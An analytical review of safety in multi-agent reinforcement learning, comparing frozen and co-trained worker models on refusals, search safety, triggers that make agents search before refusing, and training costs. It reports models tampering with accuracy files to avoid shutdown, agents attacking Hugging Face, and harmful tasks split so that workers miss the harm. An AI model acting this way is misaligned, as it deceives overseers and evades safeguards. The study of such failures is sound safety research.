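Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. All four had already gone through instruction tuning, the stage in which chat models usually learn to refuse. As in Search-R1, the researchers trained the models on factual questions and rewarded them mainly for correct answers. They trained each model once with every combination of algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and search engine (Google or an offline copy of Wikipedia), for a total of 16 runs.

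They then gave the models 871 harmful requests, such as how to launder money. A judge model scored the responses on three measures, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

- Refusal: how firmly the response refuses
- Answer safety: how harmless the whole response is
- Search safety: how harmless each search query is

Human raters came within one point of the judge, on its original five-point scale, in 82% to 92% of cases.

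| Model and search engine | Refusal, before → after | Answer safety, before → after | Search safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 → 92.5 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, Google | 95.8 → 91.1 | 95.0 → 91.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 → 97.1 | 96.9 → 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, Google | 98.8 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 96.2 | 37.5 |

Training did little damage to safety as measured by what the models told the user. Refusal changed by less than 2 points in three of the four rows, and answer safety fell by at most 4 points.

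The trained models' search queries scored worse than their refusals. A trained model often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering, but it could also refuse and still search for the harmful thing. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety. The paper gives no matching search scores for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe searching came from training. The original Llama usually refused outright and rarely searched.

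A worker already acts when it sends a search query, and the results enter its context even if it then refuses in its report. A refusal test for workers would therefore have to score their queries as well as their reports.

Instruction tuning affected refusal far more than any of these changes did. Base models scored only 31 to 43 for refusal, and MATPO's training started from a base model.

### Searching before refusing

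The researchers also tested the models with a short trigger that makes them search before they can refuse. Search safety for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7. After one harmful query, the trained models often sent several more, each about a different step of the harmful task.

The paper's headline figure is a fall in search safety of up to 68.6%. The abstract describes this as relative to the original models, but the figure matches the drop in the trained model's own score when the trigger is added: (72.3 − 22.7) ÷ 72.3 = 68.6%. The trigger also works on the original models, and the next table compares them with the trained models. The trained models' scores are averages over four versions of the trigger, with Wikipedia as the search engine.

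| With the trigger | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B, original | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, trained | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |

This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give the original models' scores for each version of the trigger. But it suggests that training lowered search safety by 6 or 7 points and had little effect on refusals. The trained models in the table used PPO. GRPO, the usual choice for multi-agent training, lowered search safety further.

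The effect is fairly well supported, though smaller than the headline suggests. It appeared in both model families, and search safety fell over 200 training steps while accuracy rose. Yang and colleagues think the reward favours queries that closely repeat the question, because these tend to find the answer. When the question is harmful, such queries are harmful too.

Something like the trigger may occur in ordinary use. An orchestrator usually instructs a search worker to search, which could make the worker send a query before any refusal. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary instructions have this effect.

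### A direction inside the model

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the hidden states at the point where a harmful query begins, did the same for harmless queries, and subtracted:

direction = average for harmful queries − average for harmless queries

The direction was scaled to length 1, and a hidden state's projection onto it measures how far the state lies towards the harmful side. After 200 steps of GRPO, the projections were about 2.5 times as large as in the original models.

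Yang and colleagues then added twice this direction to the original Qwen model's hidden states while it responded to triggered requests. The number of safe queries rose from 78 to 158, out of about 267, so the direction does influence what the model searches for. But the paper defines the direction as pointing towards harmful queries, so adding it should have reduced the number of safe ones. The paper may have reversed the sign for this test. Or the direction may partly represent the model's recognition that a request is harmful, which would make it more cautious. In that case, larger projections would not explain why the trained models searched less safely.

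### A repair that needs only harmless questions

The researchers used the direction to change the reward:

reward = task reward − 16 × projection, if the projection is positive

A frozen copy of the original model processes the text written by the model in training, up to the start of the query, and the trainer computes the projection from the frozen copy's hidden states. The model in training can therefore lower the penalty only by writing different text, not just by changing its own hidden states.

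This works with harmless questions because some harmless queries also fall slightly on the harmful side. For Qwen, about 10% did, with an average projection of 0.04. At that projection, a correct answer earns 1 − 16 × 0.04 = 0.36 instead of 1, so GRPO favours equally correct attempts that avoid the penalty. By step 50, fewer than 1% of the queries incurred it.

After 200 steps, search safety with the trigger was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the original models' 37.0 and 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, and the penalty added only 0.3% to the computation. But the repair only restores search safety to about its original level, which was already low, and Llama's refusal score ended more than 4 points below the original's. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data did not improve the results further.

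Penalizing queries for positive projections onto a random direction did not restore search safety, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the particular direction matters. But no query had a positive projection onto the random direction, so the penalty was always zero and the run was the same as ordinary training. Reversing the random direction would have penalized every query and made a better test.

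A developer could add this penalty to a co-trained worker's reward without a safety judge, but the penalty might miss harmful requests that an orchestrator has split up.

### Other evidence on harmless training data

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews earlier studies of chat models, which found that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals, though less than training on harmful data does. Plaut's own experiment, which used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, had a more encouraging result. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files.

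The models behaved unsafely on these tasks from the start, so Plaut first trained them for safety and then for helpfulness, using DPO both times. The measure of how much safety survived was:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

With made-up scores of 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 2.26 after both stages, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0) = 84%, which matches the average Plaut found.

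Co-trained workers might not do as well as Plaut's models. Plaut's safety training used the same kinds of task as the test, whereas a worker's refusals come from more general training. DPO also kept each model close to its safety-trained version during the second stage, but MATPO and WideSeek-R1 have no such constraint. Even this constraint may not be enough, since Yang and colleagues trained their search agents with a KL penalty, although a weak one.

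Developers can also include refusals in the training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used imitation to train agents that operate a computer through its screen. Agents trained only to complete tasks avoided 6.7% of attacks in a safety benchmark. With added examples of refusing and of handling risks, they avoided 66.3%. Removing the 81 refusal examples cut this to 13.0%. Adding only the risk-handling examples also raised success on ordinary desktop tasks from 49.0% to 53.2%. Although the study used imitation, a developer could give a worker similar examples before or between rounds of reinforcement learning.

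### Three models competing for one place

Refusal tests don't cover everything that can go wrong while several models train. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B in parallel on ordinary programming problems. They told each copy in its system prompt that all but the most accurate of the three would be permanently shut down. The prompt also gave the copies' recorded accuracies (0.75, 0.80 and 0.70) and the names of the files that held them. The trainer ran the code the models wrote, so a model could add lines that changed those files.

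The researchers repeated the training ten times for each model, and all three models altered the accuracy records in some runs. The model with the highest recorded accuracy did so least often, and the two behind it did so substantially more often. The paper charts these rates without giving exact figures. It does give figures for single models that received only background information and no suggestion to cheat. Under those conditions, Llama 3.1 8B altered recorded results in three of four scenarios.

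This experiment does not show that training caused the tampering, because the system prompt supplied the motive and there was no frozen copy for comparison. In another of the paper's tests, the system prompt told a single model to leak data. Training on the coding reward made leaks rarer, because outputs that leaked data usually failed to solve the problem. Adding a reward for following the system prompt made leaks more common.

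The experiment also differs from an orchestrated system, where workers normally share the reward instead of competing for it. Preserving refusals might not prevent this kind of behaviour. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave Llama extra training in refusing harmful requests, its risky behaviour during later training hardly changed.

### What freezing protects

Training a worker on task reward can weaken its inherited safety training, and freezing the worker prevents this. The search-agent results suggest the benefit of freezing may be modest, at about 7 points of search safety for Qwen with the trigger.

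Other trained parts of a system can still change what a frozen model does. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of frozen models that pass hidden states to one another instead of text. Small links convert one model's hidden states into input for the next. The researchers trained only these links, on harmless tasks, and scored each team's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100.

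| Team | Communicating in text | Communicating through trained links |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three models in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 |

In the two-model team, the probability that the final model began with a refusal fell from 0.84 to 0.29. When Huzaifa and colleagues forced its first word to be "Sorry", the compliance score dropped from 31.1 to 1.6. The frozen model could still refuse, but the links had made it much less likely to start a refusal.

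An orchestrator that writes ordinary text has less control over a worker than these links do. The comparison also changes the form of communication and adds training at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Still, it shows that changing a worker's input can make it much more compliant even when its weights stay the same.

A worker also can't refuse a request that it doesn't recognize as harmful. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested a GPT-5 orchestrator directing a Claude Sonnet 4.5 worker that operated a computer, using 80 tasks that had led to unsafe outcomes in earlier runs. Splitting the tasks removed the signs of harm from the worker's instructions, which left the orchestrator as the only effective safeguard. The orchestrator blocked 5 tasks when it had to split them finely and 15 when it could hand each one over whole. The paper attributes the difference to the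 fuller plan in the second case, which made the harm easier to recognize. If so, training an orchestrator to divide work more finely could weaken its refusals too.

### Freezing and co-training compared on safety

Neither Yang and colleagues nor *The Missing Half* compared frozen and co-trained workers under the same orchestrator. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison that also measures refusals, though the field is busy and one may exist. The closest experiment is in *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which pairs a conversation agent that answers the user with a feedback agent. If the feedback agent flags the answer as unsafe or needlessly cautious, it writes advice and the conversation agent revises. The feedback agent instructs another model, somewhat as an orchestrator does, but it doesn't divide up a task.

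Both agents started as Llama 3.1 8B with separate weights. The conversation agent earned 1 for an answer that was safe and not needlessly cautious, and 0 otherwise. Most of the feedback agent's reward came from the change its advice produced:

improvement reward = reward of the revised answer − reward of the first answer

The feedback agent received +1 when its advice turned an unsafe answer into a good one and −1 when it spoiled a good answer. It received this reward only if it had also judged the first answer correctly.

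Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the pair with both agents learning and again with the conversation agent frozen throughout. The figures are average percentages, and lower is better.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation agent alone, untrained | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Both agents, untrained | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback agent trained, conversation agent frozen | 5.1 | 14.2 |
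| Both agents trained | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Training only the feedback agent, with the conversation agent frozen, accounted for most of the improvement against attacks, but the pair then refused slightly more harmless requests than it had without training. Training both agents nearly halved those refusals and made attacks a little less successful.

As in Self-RedTeam, however, the reward directly favoured safe answers. The search-agent results suggest that with a task reward, a frozen worker could instead be somewhat safer than a co-trained one.

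## What the cases have in common: costs, stated reasons and safety

Seven of the ten systems in the table below were trained for task success. Their developers explain the choice between frozen and trained workers by credit assignment, stability, cost or performance. The last three systems were trained to make a model safer, and only their developers report safety results.

| System | Weights that change | Reason the researchers give | Safety measures reported |
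|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Agent Swarm | Orchestrator's | Ambiguous credit and unstable training | None |
| Conductor | Orchestrator's | None for the open workers; the closed ones are out of reach | None |
| Puppeteer | Orchestrator's | The system can grow without extensive retraining | None, according to Zhang |
| MATPO | One shared set | One model needs less infrastructure than several | None |
| WideSeek-R1 | One shared set | Joint training gives the best performance | None, but warns of misuse |
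| M-GRPO | Both models' | Planning and searching are too different to share weights | None |
| Dr. MAS | One shared set or every model's | To find and fix a cause of instability | None, but warns of misuse |
| Self-RedTeam | One shared set | Affordable, and the model finds its own blind spots | Harmful responses and needless refusals |
| AdvGame | Both models' | Sharing mixes opposing aims and leaves the attacker in the released model | Harmful responses and needless refusals |
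| MAGIC | Both models', in turns | Opposing aims produce conflicting updates | Harmful responses and needless refusals |

In AdvGame, safety was a reason to give the attacker and defender separate weights, not to freeze either model. None of the ten papers cites protecting a worker's refusals as a reason for freezing it.

The cost of computation may have mattered more than the table suggests. Neither Moonshot nor Sakana gives it as a reason, but Moonshot began with small workers to save computation, and Sakana's two GPUs could not have fully trained the Conductor's open workers.

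### Memory and gradient work

With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. With model sizes in billions of parameters, this gives:

memory in GB ≈ 16 × trained parameters + 2 × frozen parameters

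The table applies this to an orchestrator and workers with 7 billion parameters each.

| Arrangement | One worker | Three different worker models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, all trained | 224 GB | 448 GB |
| Orchestrator trained, workers frozen | 126 GB | 154 GB |
| One shared model in every role | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| API-only workers | 112 GB | 112 GB |

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that training stores) and the extra copies of the weights that many trainers keep for generating rollouts. With one worker, freezing it takes 98 GB less memory than training both models, a 44% reduction, but 14 GB more than sharing weights.

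Even that 14 GB difference can disappear if the trainer uses a KL penalty, since such trainers usually keep a frozen reference copy of the starting model. If the frozen worker is the same checkpoint, one copy could in principle serve as both, and the total would stay at 126 GB. A shared model would also need the reference copy, which would raise its total to 126 GB.

Adapters nearly remove the memory argument for freezing the worker. A frozen 7-billion-parameter base model takes 14 GB, and training an adapter with 1% as many parameters takes about 1.1 GB. Training separate adapters for the orchestrator and the worker therefore takes about 16.2 GB, compared with 15.1 GB if the worker runs on the unmodified base. Freezing saves much more memory when developers train all the weights of a very large model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a second trained model with a trillion parameters would add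 16 TB, while a frozen copy would add 2 TB.

Freezing also saves the work of calculating gradients for the worker's text. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more, so freezing avoids about three quarters of the arithmetic for each token the worker writes. It also avoids processing the web pages in the worker's context a second time, which training would require even though the trainer masks them from the loss.

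The saving in time is much smaller. A model generates text one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently, whereas the trainer can process all the tokens in a finished transcript at once. This is why rollouts could take up nearly 90% of each WideSeek-R1 training step, even though training on a token takes more arithmetic than generating it.

### The cost of rollouts

Zhang gives a formula for the cost of one rollout with *K* workers:

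cost ≈ sum over the *K* workers of (tokens × cost per token + tool calls × cost per tool call) + the orchestrator's own cost

The token count includes both what the worker reads and what it writes. The orchestrator's cost covers writing its own text and combining reports, and it rises with the number of workers and events. Zhang describes the tool term as a latency and the token term as a cost, so adding them requires a common unit. If that unit is waiting time and the workers run in parallel, the sum overstates the delay, because the orchestrator waits only for the slowest worker.

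Suppose, using invented prices, that each of the three workers in the suffrage example handles 20,000 tokens at $1 per million and makes five searches at half a cent each. Each worker then costs 2 cents for tokens and 2.5 cents for searches. With 1 cent for the orchestrator, the rollout costs 14.5 cents, and a GRPO group of eight rollouts costs $1.16. Training on 10,000 such questions would cost $11,600, not counting the cost of updating the weights. Freezing the workers would not reduce this bill, because the formula does not depend on whether they learn.

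Published totals are easy to misuse in such estimates. Kimi K2.6's limit of 4,000 steps applies to the whole swarm, so a run that used all 300 workers and all 4,000 steps would average about 13 steps per worker. Multiplying the limit by the number of workers, which gives 1.2 million steps, is a form of double counting that Zhang warns against.

Zhang estimates that a multi-agent rollout costs 10 to 100 times as much as a single-agent one. The chart comparing the two is a schematic estimate, not a measurement, and the ratio depends heavily on transcript length and tool speed. Most academic systems in the survey use rollouts of 10 to 100 steps, whereas Moonshot reports up to 1,500 for Kimi K2.5, so cost measurements from small research systems may not apply to large swarms.

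Developers can also reduce the time spent on rollouts without freezing the workers. MarsRL works on different stages of several rollouts at once, so that fewer agents sit idle. Agent Lightning, from Microsoft Research, generates rollouts and updates weights in separate processes, so that neither has to wait for the other. With separate processes, a worker that is still being trained may generate text with outdated weights. Freezing the worker avoids this problem, and the trainer never has to send new weights to the machines that run it.

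Freezing the workers can also reduce the compute needed for rollouts, because a developer can start with small workers and switch to larger ones later, as Moonshot did. If the workers were co-trained, switching would discard whatever the small ones had learned, unless the developer found a way to transfer it.

Training only the orchestrator requires the least gradient computation, and it takes less memory than training separate models. However, it may not require the least total computation to reach a given score. M-GRPO did better with a co-trained worker, and nobody has published a comparison for these research systems with equal total computing budgets.

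### How common frozen workers are

Zhang describes orchestrator-only training as the most common arrangement, based on a survey of work available by May 4, 2026. Zhang considered 116 records and kept 84. Of these, 51 deal directly with systems of several language models, and the other 33 provide background, such as benchmarks, safety research and older work on multi-agent learning.

Zhang assigned the labels alone, after reading each paper's abstract and methods section and any public code or data. Nobody else labelled the papers independently, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed. Zhang acknowledges this in the survey, and its data are public, including a log of the 32 excluded records.

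The database has 18 fields for each work, including the type of reward, the level at which credit is assigned and how the agents are organized. None records which models' weights change, so nobody can check the claim about frozen workers by counting entries.

The survey's examples give little support to its claim that training only the orchestrator is most common. It lists three examples of that arrangement (the first stage of Kimi's training, Puppeteer, and Agent Q-Mix, which learns how agents should communicate) and nine across the two arrangements in which several roles learn. However, these examples are only illustrations, and companies may freeze workers more often than researchers do.

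Zhang also calls orchestrator-only training "credit-assignment safest". "Safest" here refers to the training signal, since a trainer that updates no workers cannot reward or punish the wrong one. Orchestrator-only training would be just as safe in this sense even if the orchestrator learned to reword harmful assignments until a frozen worker accepted them.

### How little safety the survey finds

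One chart in the survey sorts selected works into 14 rows and marks whether each row addresses safety. Ten rows have no safety mark, three are marked as giving indirect evidence, and one is marked as studying safety directly. That row contains three benchmarks, TAMAS, AgentDojo and WASP, which test how well agents withstand attacks. The chart is coarse, since it groups MAGIC with three methods that are not about safety and marks the whole row as indirect evidence. But the unmarked rows include nearly all the training methods for cooperating agents.

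The safety research that Zhang did collect mostly concerns attacks from outside. Many of these works study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Prompt injection is more dangerous in a system with several workers, because one worker can pass the instructions on in its report and the orchestrator may treat the report as trustworthy. AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Zhang considers TAMAS the benchmark in the collection most specific to multi-agent systems. None of the safety benchmarks measures how well the agents collaborate or how much time they save by working in parallel.

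The survey lists 15 open problems, three of them about safety: prompt injection that spreads between agents, how hard it is for a person to intervene partway through a task, and the isolation of workers that an orchestrator creates while running. The list does not include the loss of refusals during training. The survey's table of eight kinds of attack also omits it, which is less surprising because a worker can lose its refusals without an attacker.

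Zhang proposes a checklist of what researchers should report about a multi-agent evaluation. It covers the agents' roles, the size of each rollout, the rewards, the finest level at which credit is assigned, and whether the logs separate untrusted text and human interventions. It omits which models' weights changed and the refusal rates before and after training. Adding those two items would let readers compare frozen and co-trained workers across papers.

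### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products in which several agents work in parallel. OpenAI presents Codex, its programming product, as a command center for such agents. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool, Claude Code, describes built-in workers and how users can define more. Anthropic also had 16 copies of Claude build a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines over about 2,000 sessions. According to Zhang, neither company says in this public material whether it used reinforcement learning to teach its models to work as a team, or whether it froze the workers.

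That silence leaves several arrangements possible. A company could train one model to work alone and then use it as both orchestrator and worker with different prompts, as developers did in early multi-agent systems. It could train shared weights on multi-agent tasks, or train only the orchestrator and keep the workers frozen. A product that starts several copies of a model looks much the same to its users in all three cases.

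The survey has six entries on commercial systems: two about Moonshot, one about OpenAI and three about Anthropic. It has none about Google, so it provides no evidence about Google's practice. None of the six entries is a system card, the document in which a developer reports safety tests of a new model. A system card would be a natural place to describe how workers were trained, but the survey does not cover whether those from 2026 do so.

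OpenAI has published more about the safety of training in general. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

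The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines under three headings:

- Alignment training, which includes cleaning up training data and not rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task
- Containment, which includes attacking the company's own sandboxes to find gaps
- Monitoring, which includes a live system that can pause a run automatically

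The summary includes no separate rules for orchestrators and workers, though a newspaper article could easily leave them out. Under OpenAI's wording, the documentation requirement would apply even if the workers are frozen, because training an orchestrator is still reinforcement learning. A useful safety case for such a run would have to specify which models were being trained.

Some of the measures matter more with several agents. The guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. For a team, investigators would need every worker's transcript as well as the orchestrator's, because the orchestrator's log contains only the instructions it sent and the reports it received.

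### Ignored, or handled elsewhere

Papers on cooperative training lack safety results. The researchers may not have considered safety, or they may have dealt with it before this stage of training or at deployment and left it out of the paper.

The lack of any mention of safety is only weak evidence that researchers ignored it rather than handled it elsewhere. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that 95% of researchers who ignored safety would publish nothing about it, while 80% of those who handled it elsewhere would leave it out of their training paper. Finding no mention of safety then raises the probability that they ignored it only from 50% to 54%.

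Expense is not a convincing reason for leaving out a refusal test. Yang and colleagues tested their search agents with 871 harmful requests. Trying each request once before and once after training takes 1,742 attempts, about 3% of the 51,200 that the Conductor made during training. For research prototypes such as MATPO and WideSeek-R1, it seems more likely that refusals were outside the scope of the study, which is a better description than "ignored". A paper on whether a 4-billion-parameter model can fill in tables has limited space, and the researchers may never have intended to deploy the model.

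Earlier safety training can protect a worker only if the worker received it and its effects persist through later training. MATPO's base model probably had little safety training, and nobody has reported whether the effects persisted in WideSeek-R1. A frozen worker keeps the effects of any safety training it had, as long as the finished product uses the same weights.

The case for safety work at deployment is stronger for large developers, and OpenAI has described such an approach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's behavior. At deployment, it relies more on the model's own alignment and the controls around the model. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Similarly, the risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May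 2026) applies to models deployed to customers and, in some cases, models used internally.

Under such an arrangement, a paper about training could omit safety tests because another team runs them later. The developer could also accept weaker refusals during training, as long as the model stays contained and the final version passes its tests. A worker checkpoint used only to train an orchestrator might never need a deployment review.

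OpenAI treats interaction between agents as a risk during training. In one of its sandbox tests, teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company introduced tighter controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that attack as one reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. These measures limit the damage agents can do during training, but they do not show whether a worker has become more willing to follow harmful instructions.

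Tests before deployment can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Ordinary refusal tests could also miss a worker's failures, because they do not split harmful requests into parts.

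Zhang points out that the software around a model determines the prompts it receives and the actions it can take, so a model tuned in one setup may behave differently in another. Testing the released model as a chat assistant would therefore give only partial assurance about how it behaves as a worker. Some safeguards don't depend on the model. Claude Code, for example, can restrict which tools each worker may use, and this works equally well with frozen and trained workers.

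OpenAI's practices are not evidence about Moonshot, Sakana or university researchers. Besides the missing safety tests, Zhang found no public explanation of how Moonshot isolates the workers its orchestrator creates. Moonshot may have tested for safety and isolated the workers without publishing that work. For Kimi, the published evidence doesn't favor either explanation.
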